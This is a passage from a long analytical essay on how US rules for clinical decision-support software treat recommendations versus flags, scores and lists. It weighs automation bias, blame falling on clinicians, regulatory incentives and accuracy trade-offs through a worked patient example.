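A "breakdown" in these experiments also meant that the automation stopped and the operator had to do the task by hand. Dr. Lund's software is more likely to keep running and be wrong. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice under situation awareness, where the average effect was smaller and the experiments disagreed. Five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain.

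Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

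Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the aid. A valve failed while the support system kept working, so the crews never had to cope with losing the aid or with wrong advice from it. The experimenters measured awareness by asking which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the model, since they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. These are good objections, especially the one about the valve, because a trial in which the aid never fails cannot show what happens when it does. But Wickens and colleagues also concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that the question remains open there. The defenders of the restriction therefore have fairly good laboratory evidence but very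 little from experts at work.

The FDA cited none of this research in 2022. Instead, it cited in a footnote a six-page conference paper by Cummings, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), which discusses earlier findings, mainly from aviation and military command. Cummings argues that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer produces a solution, that time pressure makes this worse, and that designers of time-critical systems should keep operators actively involved. The paper supports the FDA's worry about single answers and urgent decisions, but it does not test a single answer against a list and is not about medicine.

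Cummings's argument does not show that a list solves the problem. A ranked list is also a computer-generated solution, and Dr. Lund can take the first item without reading the second. The FDA wrote only that automation bias "may be more likely" with a single output. The line it drew in 2022 almost reversed the order of the four stages. Ranked lists of treatments passed, although they help select an action, while risk scores failed, although they are only analysis.

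### Evidence for and against

So far the restriction only tells designers what to leave out. In his 2023 position paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, computer scientist Tim Miller proposed what to provide instead. He starts from the finding that people often ignore recommendations they don't trust and follow other recommendations blindly. Adding explanations has not reliably fixed this, because people often don't engage with them. He argues that the recommendations themselves are the problem, because they take control away from people and don't fit how people make decisions, which is by thinking of possible answers and testing them.

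In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the person chooses a hypothesis and the software supplies evidence for and against it, without recommending an answer. The person can then try another hypothesis, including one the software's model rates as unlikely. This goes further than the evidence display in Dr. Lund's clinic, where the software has already limited the question to cardiovascular risk.

Suppose Dr. Lund wonders whether Mr. Doyle's reading of 152/94 is temporary. She enters that hypothesis, and the software lists the evidence for it (a reading of 134/84 from last spring and today's knee pain, which can raise blood pressure) and against it (his weight and a reading of 148/90 from two years ago). The listed knee pain leads her to ask what he takes for it. He has been taking supermarket ibuprofen three times a day for a month. Ibuprofen can also raise blood pressure, and his record does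 not show that he takes it. She suggests a different painkiller and asks him to come back in a few weeks. If his blood pressure is normal then, his estimated risk falls to 9%, just under the threshold for the flag.

Dr. Lund could have asked the same question after reading "Start a blood-pressure drug". Miller expects that she would have been less likely to, because she would have been deciding whether to accept a recommendation rather than investigating a hypothesis.

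Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later gave the idea a mathematical form in *Towards the New XAI*. They use the *weight of evidence*, which compares how probable a piece of evidence $e$ is if the hypothesis $h$ is true with how probable it is if $h$ is false:

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, adding their weights to the starting log-odds gives the final log-odds. The formula in Dr. Lund's clinic has much the same form. The 0.7 for smoking roughly doubles the odds of a heart attack or stroke, and the −0.3 for the normal BNP cuts them by about a quarter. Together the four items add 1.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about four, from 0.055 to 0.22, a probability of 18%.

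An evaluative display would show these weights without the total. A doctor could easily add them up herself, but she would see the individual weights first and could leave out the blood pressure if she distrusted the reading.

In behavioural experiments, Le and colleagues found that people given evidence in this way made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the software, than people given a recommendation. Under-reliance also rose slightly, meaning that people more often failed to use the software when it would have helped. A design that makes people less inclined to follow software will probably lead them to reject some good advice as well as bad.

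### The patient's preferences

Another argument for the restriction applies even when the software is accurate. If 18% is exactly right, whether Mr. Doyle should take a drug still depends on how bad he finds the treatment. The drug would lower his risk by nine percentage points. It is worth taking if he regards ten years of tablets and extra dizziness as about as bad as a 5% chance of a heart attack, but not if he regards them as about as bad as a 15% chance.

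"Start a blood-pressure drug" relies on an assumption about what Mr. Doyle wants. The ranked list does too, though less obviously, because it sorts the options by risk alone. The 18% relies on no such assumption. This argument still holds if the software becomes more accurate, whereas the argument from automation bias may not. But a designer could weaken this argument by having the software ask Mr. Doyle about his preferences first.

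### What the case needs from the doctor

All of this assumes that Dr. Lund has time. She has seven minutes, and reading evidence on both sides of two hypotheses takes longer than reading a one-line conclusion. If she skips the evidence, she may rely on habit or whichever item stands out instead of the judgment that the restriction was supposed to protect.

She also has to be able to judge what she reads. The people who most need protection from wrong advice may also be the least able to manage without any. Wrong information hurt the pilots most in unfamiliar conditions, and wrong suggestions hurt inexperienced radiologists far more than experienced ones. A newly qualified doctor shown only four weights might do no better than one shown a mistaken recommendation.

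Finally, she has to have information that the software lacks, as she does here about the ibuprofen, the dizziness and Mr. Doyle's feelings about tablets. If she had only the formula's four inputs, and the formula was well tested, drawing the conclusion herself would probably add nothing but occasional mistakes. The case is therefore strongest where the doctor examines and talks to the patient, and weaker where she sees little beyond the record.

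A more basic objection is that choosing what to show, from the four values to the flag's 10% line, is itself a judgment. Defenders can concede this, because the four-stage model counts filtering and analysis as automation. An aid that displays only the most threatening aircraft is more automated than one that displays them all, even though neither tells the pilot what to do. Defenders claim only that a bad filter does less harm than a bad command, because the person still has to choose and may notice that something is missing. The pilot experiment supports this, but it also shows that the smaller harm can be serious, since pilots with a wrong status display did worse than pilots with no display.

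Miller proposes letting the doctor choose the question, so that the software's top hypothesis no longer determines what she sees. This gives her more control over the selection, but only within what the software can retrieve. She would still have to ask Mr. Doyle to learn of his brothers' heart attacks, because the software would not show them.

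## The case that it only hides the software's influence

Critics of the restriction doubt that a misleading flag or list does much less harm in an ordinary clinic than a bad recommendation does. Their argument began with accidents in other industries. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

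One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and the newspapers blamed human error. The operators had drawn their own conclusion from the readings, without instructions from a machine, and took the blame for it. A non-conclusory output puts a doctor in roughly the same position.

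Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again.

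Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. Two well-known accidents can show that people who had little control are sometimes blamed, but not how often this happens.

Green (2022) extends the argument from accidents to rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress the official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and they shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

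In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the mistake behind such rules the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm lacks some human ability, so they add a human and expect the combined system to have it. But a doctor working with software has weaknesses, such as automation bias, that neither has alone. Crootof and colleagues suspect, without offering a count, that many of these humans are only stand-ins, whose presence shows that somebody did something about the risk.

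### How influence gets through without a recommendation

Mr. Doyle's visit can go wrong in four separate ways even if the software never recommends anything.

The software selects and ranks information. Mr. Doyle came in about his knee, but the screen shows a cardiovascular risk, so Dr. Lund spends most of her seven minutes on his heart. Green points out that people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm highlights. The software lists the drug first because it sorts options by how much they lower the risk. If it sorted them by side effects, stopping smoking, which lowers the risk nearly as much, would probably come first. Neither list would include a change of painkiller, because the ibuprofen isn't in his record.

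A flag also contains a threshold that someone else set. Let $M$ be the harm of failing to flag a patient who will have a heart attack or stroke, and $F$ the harm of flagging one who won't. Flagging a patient whose risk is $p$ does more good than harm if $pM > (1-p)F$. A threshold of $t$ is therefore right only for someone who believes that

$$\frac{M}{F}=\frac{1-t}{t}$$

Whoever sets the threshold at 10% treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless flag, and whoever sets it at 20% treats it as four times as bad. Mr. Doyle, whose risk is 18%, would be flagged at a clinic that used 10% but not at one that used 20%. Dr. Lund sees only the flag, "Raised cardiovascular risk", so at the second clinic she would see nothing and have nothing to disagree with. Showing her the 18% would solve this problem, though not the others.

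Dr. Lund may also lack the time or the means to check. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared to catch AI errors, and even a well-prepared doctor with enough time would miss some. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts one of his examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of the disease.

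The same could happen with Mr. Doyle's calculator. Suppose the right weight for smoking among patients like him is 1.2 rather than 0.7. His total would then be −1.0 and his risk 27%. Dr. Lund can confirm that he smokes, and she can follow the sum, which is roughly what Criterion 4 requires. But she would need ten years of outcomes for well over a hundred similar patients to discover that 0.7 is too low. If the maker's validation studies included such patients, she might learn of the problem from the documents. Otherwise the calculation will look reasonable. AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, describes clinicians as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with limited insight into how the software reached its result.

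Finally, the clinician's signature can hide how others shaped the decision. Suppose Dr. Lund prescribes the drug, and Mr. Doyle faints and breaks his hip. His record shows that she gave a blood-pressure drug to a man who gets dizzy when he stands up, but not who set the 10% line, who decided to rank treatments by risk alone, or who booked thirty patients into her day. *Beyond Automation* (2026) objects to assigning responsibility by "placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway". In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the governance of medical AI puts responsibility on individual clinicians and obscures the role of institutions.

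There is some evidence that people do assign blame this way. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports on an article by Myers and co-authors, who cite research in which people consistently saw the physician as the most liable party when AI contributed to a bad outcome, ahead of health care organizations, vendors and regulators. These are perceptions of liability, and courts may decide differently. Doctors may not fully feel this responsibility while they are deciding. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) interviewed trainee general practitioners in Germany, who agreed that "the LLM [large language model] said so" is no justification. They also said that its support made decisions feel easier, which several found potentially misleading because their responsibility had not shrunk.

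Signing the decision may make Dr. Lund accountable for it, but selection, thresholds and the lack of time or means to check all affect whether the decision is Dr. Lund's own.

### The incentive to stop short of a conclusion

The American exemption also gives companies a commercial reason to prefer software that only informs. Crootof and colleagues call this regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its product to fall under the rule that is cheaper to comply with.

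The company behind Dr. Lund's calculator can avoid the cost and delay of FDA clearance by showing a ranked list instead of "Start a blood-pressure drug", even though both outputs use the same 0.7 for smoking. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who invite companies to consult them about the guidance, broadly welcome the looser approach the FDA has taken since January 2026, but even they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

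The restriction is meant to protect patients by preserving the clinician's judgment, but critics argue that it also removes the outside check on the software, leaving the clinician as the only safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the general result as a shift of responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

It is unclear how often companies choose a display for this reason. Crootof and colleagues give the example of Sepsis Watch, an alert system from Duke University, whose team worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. This shows that developers pay attention to the distinction, but a conscientious developer would also ask the regulator how a product is classified. The example is also dated, because the FDA has listed sepsis alarms as devices since September 2022.

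Plenty of unreviewed software is in use, whatever the motives behind it. *The AI tools shaping patient care may be operating outside regulatory oversight*, an article about a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, says that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals use risk scores and deterioration alerts in their workflow, and that the FDA has never reviewed many of these tools.

"Only safeguard" is too strong for some of those hospitals. A large teaching hospital can test a risk score on its own patients before using it, and can turn it off if it performs badly. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Price argues that smaller or underfunded hospitals lack the expertise and staff for this, so the work falls to their clinicians. The critics' description fits Dr. Lund much better if she works in a small practice.

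### How much review would add

The incentive matters only if FDA review would have caught a problem. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) casts doubt on whether it would. Lunde searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of each AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
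|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde attributes this partly to misaligned financial incentives and partly to review routes that let a maker rely on a product's similarity to an earlier one. If the calculator had gone through such a route, the FDA might have asked whether about 18% of patients with Mr. Doyle's score go on to have a heart attack or stroke. It probably would not have asked for a trial showing that patients have fewer heart attacks and strokes when their doctors use the calculator.

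These figures don't show that the FDA's review is worthless. A search like this is likely to miss company studies that nobody registered or published, and a device without an outcome trial may still have had its accuracy tested. An accuracy test might have exposed the wrong weight for smoking if it included enough patients like Mr. Doyle. There is also no comparison group, because makers of exempt software don't have to register it and so nobody has a comparable list of exempt products to search.

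Device status also brings duties after sale, but these are limited. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, observes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. A specific injury with an obvious link to the software may be reported to the FDA, but regular reporting does not cover worse performance in one group of patients or a tool that fits badly into a hospital's routine. According to The Regulatory Review's account of Price's work, the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

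Because the FDA's check is light, a maker that skips it avoids little scrutiny, which weakens the complaint about avoiding review. But it strengthens the critics' broader point. Even if the company had taken "Start a blood-pressure drug" through the FDA, Dr. Lund would still have received the recommendation with little evidence of its effect on patients, and she would still have had to sign.

Most of the critics' case therefore applies to any software that relies on human oversight, whether or not the software states a conclusion. Green, Crootof and Price could make nearly all the same arguments against a chatbot that prescribes under supervision. The objection specific to the restriction is that it exempts software from review in exchange for weaker wording.

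### Whether weaker influence is worth the exchange

Defenders reply that reducing the software's influence helps even if some remains. A ranked list still influences Dr. Lund, but if it influences her less than a single recommendation does, she will catch more of the software's errors. The icing experiment with pilots offers some support for this.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse unreviewed software is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software reviewed by the FDA is wrong for 10 patients in 100, and that doctors follow half of its errors when it states a recommendation. Five patients in 100 then get the wrong treatment because of it. If doctors shown a list follow only 35% of the errors, the list is safer as long as the unreviewed software is wrong for fewer than about 14 patients in 100 (5 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 14.3). If it is wrong for 20, seven patients get the wrong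 treatment, and the restriction has made things worse. Nobody seems to have measured the real error rates with and without review, but Lunde's findings suggest that the gap may be modest, which helps the defenders.

Another reply is that human review can be made real, and the critics largely agree on what that would take. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately be responsible for it, and they use clinical decision support as their example. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026), in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name much the same conditions. Even Green discusses giving people supporting information instead of a specific recommendation, and having them decide before they see the software's advice. Both ideas are close to what the defenders want.

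The disagreement is over whether anyone will provide these conditions. Eight more minutes for each of Dr. Lund's thirty patients would add four hours to her day. Green would require an institution to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. A harder problem, raised in Michigan Law's interview with Price, is that software that does an ophthalmologist's work could help most where there is no ophthalmologist, and requiring one to check every answer would remove that benefit. In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to test some systems on the assumption that no expert will be watching, and to audit random samples of the systems' work afterwards.

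Lawmakers could also make the exemption depend on how doctors actually use the software rather than on what the maker intended. European data protection guidance, which Crootof and colleagues cite, treats a decision as fully automated if a person routinely applies an automatically generated profile without actually influencing the result. Under a similar test, if Dr. Lund always approved the ranked list without reading it, the list would not count as support, however carefully the company had worded it.

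### What would count against the laundering claim

No evidence could disprove the laundering claim if a critic treated every doctor who agrees with the software as a rubber stamp and every doctor who disagrees as an exception that makes doctors' judgment look independent.

Elish describes a case that doesn't fit the crumple zone pattern. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians who operated it did not take the blame. Patients and others sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and because they had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. On her account, Dr. Lund is likely to take the blame if Mr. Doyle faints next week. A wrong weight for smoking would emerge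 over years and across many patients, and it might well be traced to the maker, but only if somebody was collecting the outcomes.

Each of the four mechanisms also makes a prediction that could fail.

| Mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Selection and ranking | Researchers shuffle the order of the treatments, and doctors choose the same ones as before |
| Someone else's threshold | Patients just above the 10% line get the drug no more often than patients just below it |
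| No time or means to check | Researchers plant errors in a realistic simulation, and doctors working at their normal pace catch most of them |
| The signature | After harm involving faulty software, investigators regularly trace the fault to the maker or the hospital, and not only to the doctor |

The threshold test is probably the easiest to run because it needs only a clinic's ordinary records. Patients with risks of 9.8% and 10.2% are medically almost identical. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second get a prescription, the flag explains nearly all of the difference. If the figures are 39% and 41%, the doctors are evidently deciding for themselves.

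Researchers could also test the claim that the restriction *only* hides the software's influence by showing doctors the same wrong output as a recommendation and as a flag, score or list. If doctors follow far fewer of the errors in the weaker forms, the claim is false as stated, even if all four mechanisms operate to some degree.

A large jump at the 10% line would not prove laundering by itself. Clinics install flags to change what doctors do, and a doctor may have good reason to trust one that has done well in testing. Laundering also requires a record that presents the result as the doctor's independent judgment. If Mr. Doyle's notes stated that the software had flagged him at a 10% threshold and that Dr. Lund had accepted the flag without further checks, the software's influence would be just as large, but it would not be hidden.

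## The case for letting software state its conclusion

Some people would let software state its conclusion, and would regulate it according to how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Defenders of the restriction worry that Dr. Lund will follow software when it is wrong, and critics who suspect laundering worry that she will do so while appearing to decide for herself. This third group is more concerned that she will ignore software when it is right. People often do: in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people with a wrong answer switched to the software's right one only about a third of the time.

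### What Congress wrote

The objection started with the wording of the statute. Criterion 3 covers software intended for "supporting or providing recommendations" to a clinician about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. "Start a blood-pressure drug" is a recommendation about treatment, so it qualifies on an ordinary reading. Two weeks after the FDA issued its 2022 guidance, the law firm King & Spalding pointed out in a client alert, *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, that the agency's limits on specific outputs and urgent decisions do not appear in Criterion 3.

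King & Spalding also noticed that the FDA's examples gave makers a reason to leave a conclusion implicit. One exempt program reads a woman's family history, earlier mammograms and status for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and suggests that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms. That suggestion plainly depends on a finding that her risk is high, but the program would count as a device if it displayed the risk as a score.

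Another firm's note, Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, argues that Congress can't have considered automation bias disqualifying, because all decision support involves automation. This goes too far, since Congress could have accepted some automation bias and still wanted to limit it. The note also recounts that in 1987 the FDA drafted a policy that would have exempted software as long as a competent human could intervene before it affected anyone's health. Companies complained that software was becoming too complex for clinicians to understand completely, and the FDA eventually abandoned the approach. Sidley uses this history against the 2022 guidance, but software most needs an outside check when clinicians can't fully understand it.

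Evans (2024), in *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech*, bases her objection on the burden of proof. To bring exempt software back under regulation, the government must produce evidence that the software is dangerous. The FDA got much the same result by reading Criterion 3 narrowly, without producing evidence about any product. Makers then had to show that their software was safe or equivalent to something already on the market.

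Evans also argues that the First Amendment requires Congress's arrangement, because limiting the information a doctor can draw on limits the advice she can give. In her summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she suggests that Congress has already given the FDA as much authority over CDS as the Constitution allows. That argument seems harder to win, because Dr. Lund can still tell Mr. Doyle whatever she thinks, and the company can still sell her a program that recommends the drug once the FDA has cleared the program.

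Evans cites a review of law firms' client alerts and podcasts, which found that the firms broadly agree that the guidance departs from the statute. Those firms advise companies that would like less regulation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, the textual argument is good, and politicians of both parties took it up. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy told the FDA that its guidance threatened the effective use of CDS. The agency kept its position at first. According to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, it had already received two petitions to withdraw the guidance when, in December 2024, it published a list of answers repeating the rule against single recommendations.

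### Inventing alternatives

Members of the House, led by Dan Crenshaw and Ann McLane Kuster, made a more practical complaint. In a letter quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance*, they objected that tools could not qualify for the exemption "unless they provide multiple recommendations".

Suppose a blood test shows that Mr. Doyle's thyroid is underactive. Guidelines recommend levothyroxine. Under the 2022 text, software that named only levothyroxine was a device. To stay exempt, its maker had to add something, such as dried thyroid extract from pigs, which guidelines do not recommend for routine use. Sidley makes the general point that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most probable. Dr. Lund learns nothing from the extra line, and once in a while a hurried doctor will click on it. (Since January 2026 the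 FDA has used enforcement discretion for cases like this one.)

Makers could also respond by removing features. Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, writes in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that many developers of electronic medical records deliberately left out analytical tools that would have triggered regulation. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) reports that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because getting authorization is costly and complex, while others design theirs to fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

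Nobody seems to have measured how much patients lost as a result. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) gives percentages for the accuracy and time savings lost, but no source for them. The foundation, which favours less regulation, also says developers have a reason to avoid ranking their options. If any avoided it because of the 2022 guidance, they misread it, since the FDA allowed exempt software to rank the options it listed.

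The FDA could have answered both complaints by citing Criterion 4, which requires that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Dr. Lund can't properly review a choice without knowing what the software rejected and why. On this view, the pig extract belongs on the screen, next to the reason for not using it, because the comparison is part of the basis for recommending levothyroxine.

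That argument is better than the one about lists in the 2022 guidance, but it supports a different rule, which would require makers to explain their recommendations, however many they give. Under that rule, a screen could recommend levothyroxine if it quoted the guideline and gave the reason against the extract, but it couldn't list two drugs without explanation.

A strict reading of Criterion 4 could also exclude software that the rule against single answers allows. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that large language models fail the criterion because the clinician can't inspect the calculation that produced the text, the model's explanation of its answer is just more output, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. By that argument, a chatbot would fail whether it ranked five options for Dr. Lund or named one drug. This may be too strict, because the statute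 requires the basis of the recommendation, not the workings of the model, and Dr. Lund can check a real guideline herself if she has time.

European law is closer to what this group wants. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs by default to Class IIa, a fairly low-risk class. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. "18% over ten years" and "Start a blood-pressure drug" would probably land in the same class, because either would lead to the same mistake. The drawback is that even Dr. Lund's simple calculator would be a regulated device.

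### When a recommendation beats a flag

Whether stating the conclusion helps depends partly on how accurate the software is. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat Mr. Doyle, and suppose that the doctor and the software make their mistakes independently. Let $h$ be the share of cases that the doctor gets right alone and $a$ the share that the software gets right. Let $r$ be the helpful switch rate and $w$ the harmful one. The doctor can end up right in three ways:

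- Both were right from the start, which happens in $ha$ of cases.
- The doctor was right, the software was wrong, and she kept her answer: $h(1-a)(1-w)$.
- The doctor was wrong, the software was right, and she switched: $(1-h)ar$.

If both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer, since there are only two, and nothing prompts her to change it. Her final accuracy is therefore

$$ha + h(1-a)(1-w) + (1-h)ar$$

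Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time. With recommendations, she accepts 70% of the corrections she needs but also follows half of the software's errors ($r = 0.7$, $w = 0.5$). With flags, she accepts 35% of the corrections and follows 10% of the errors ($r = 0.35$, $w = 0.1$). These rates are invented.

| Software's accuracy | Doctor alone | Doctor with flags | Doctor with recommendations | Software alone |
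|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 82.5% | 77.8% | 70% |
| 82% | 80% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 85.5% | 88.6% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 86.3% | 91.3% | 95% |

When software is right 70% of the time, the doctor does worse with its recommendations than with no software, and slightly better with its flags. When it is right 90% of the time, she does three points better with recommendations than with flags. The two displays do equally well at about 82%. A fixed rule against conclusions is therefore right only for less accurate software, but the FDA's reading of Criterion 3 does not distinguish software by accuracy.

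The break-even point also depends on the doctor. A better doctor has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. For one who is right 90% of the time, the software has to reach about 91% before recommendations are the better display. For one who is right only 60% of the time, 63% is enough. (This assumes that both doctors switch at the same rates, whereas a weaker doctor may well follow more of the errors.)

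In practice the errors won't be independent. Dr. Lund and the software use the same record, and a misleading blood pressure reading will cause errors in both. When their errors coincide, the software has fewer chances to correct her or lead her astray. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and both are wrong in 6% of cases, instead of the 2% that independence implies. Her accuracy falls from 88.6% to 87.8% with recommendations and from 85.5% to 84.5% with flags. Both displays help less, but recommendations still help more than flags. With these switch rates, the break-even point stays between 80% and 83% however much the errors overlap. Correlation would matter more if it changed the switch rates, for instance because Dr. Lund finds the software's error plausible when she might have made it herself.

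The invented gap between the two displays matters more than the overlap. The 70% and 50% figures for recommendations are well above what Berger and colleagues found for advice in general, which was 34% for helpful switches and about 20% for harmful ones. If recommendations and flags influence doctors about equally, the choice between them hardly affects accuracy, and the dispute matters less than either side thinks.

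The formula also counts every mistake equally. If missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless prescription, a display that lowers overall accuracy could still be better, provided it prevents enough missed heart attacks. This is why the third group wants to count consequences as well as accuracy.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In the table, software that is right 90% of the time does better alone than with a doctor deciding whether to accept its recommendations. With these rates, the same is true of any software that is right more than about 87% of the time. Several trials have tested whether this happens with real doctors.

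In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in 2025, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult case reports from a medical journal. The clinicians first listed up to ten possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using either ordinary search tools or those tools plus a Google language model. The right diagnosis appeared on about 34% of the unaided lists, 44% of those revised with search and 52% of those revised with the model. The model's own lists included it 59% of the time, so the clinicians would have done better by copying them. The model was already giving them possibilities rather than a single answer, so a rule favouring lists would not have prevented this loss of accuracy.

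Goh and colleagues got a different result in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, also from 2025. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The questions were about what to do for the patient, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which would be a large part of Dr. Lund's seven minutes.

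An earlier trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, started much of this discussion by testing 50 physicians on diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Gottlieb attributes part of the disappointing result to the trial's design, which put the chatbot in a separate window outside the medical record. He concludes that software should be built into the record, where it can find the relevant information itself. But the doctors may also have read the right answer and not believed it, and better integration would not fix that.

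All three trials used models from around 2023, so software in late 2026 would probably do considerably better alone. But the trials used written cases, in which somebody had already talked to the patient, examined him and decided which facts to write down. In a written version of Mr. Doyle's visit, the ibuprofen would either be in the text, where the software would find it, or be missing, and then neither the software nor the doctor could find it. In the clinic, Dr. Lund finds out by asking. The trials show that doctors often add little to software when both have the same information, but they can't show how much a doctor adds by gathering more.

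### Loss of skill

The formula treats $h$ as fixed, but a doctor who relies on software for years may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot polyps, and compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

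This was an observational study of 1,443 patients, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or which patients they saw. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off.

Loss of skill seems like a good argument for the restriction. Suppose that recommendations gradually lower a doctor's unaided accuracy from 80% to 70%, while flags leave it unchanged. If the software is right 90% of the time, her accuracy with recommendations drops from 88.6% to 85.4%. That is almost the same as her accuracy with flags, so stating the conclusion no longer has an advantage over flags. When the software is down, she gets ten more patients in every hundred wrong.

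But the colonoscopy software only flagged suspicious spots on the screen, leaving the doctor to decide what each one was and whether to remove it. If the decline in these doctors' skill is real, flags caused it, so limiting software to flags would not have prevented it. Regular practice without the software might help, whatever form its output takes.

### Testing and licensing the software

Critics of the current line disagree about what the test should be, if not the form of the output. Gottlieb would keep a version of the line. In his 2025 article, he proposes that the FDA look at how software presents its analysis rather than whether clinicians are likely to accept it in full. Tools that add to a clinician's information without making autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions would skip premarket review if their makers met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then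 use real-world evidence to check whether the tools improved decisions. His proposal drops the concern about automation bias but still favours software that leaves the decision to clinicians.

Others would treat the software more like a doctor. In a discussion from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman calls for Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. The benchmarks would draw on the work of medical specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and doctors' training. The American Medical Association has moved in a similar direction with its October framework, under which agentic AI (software that can act on its own) must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*.

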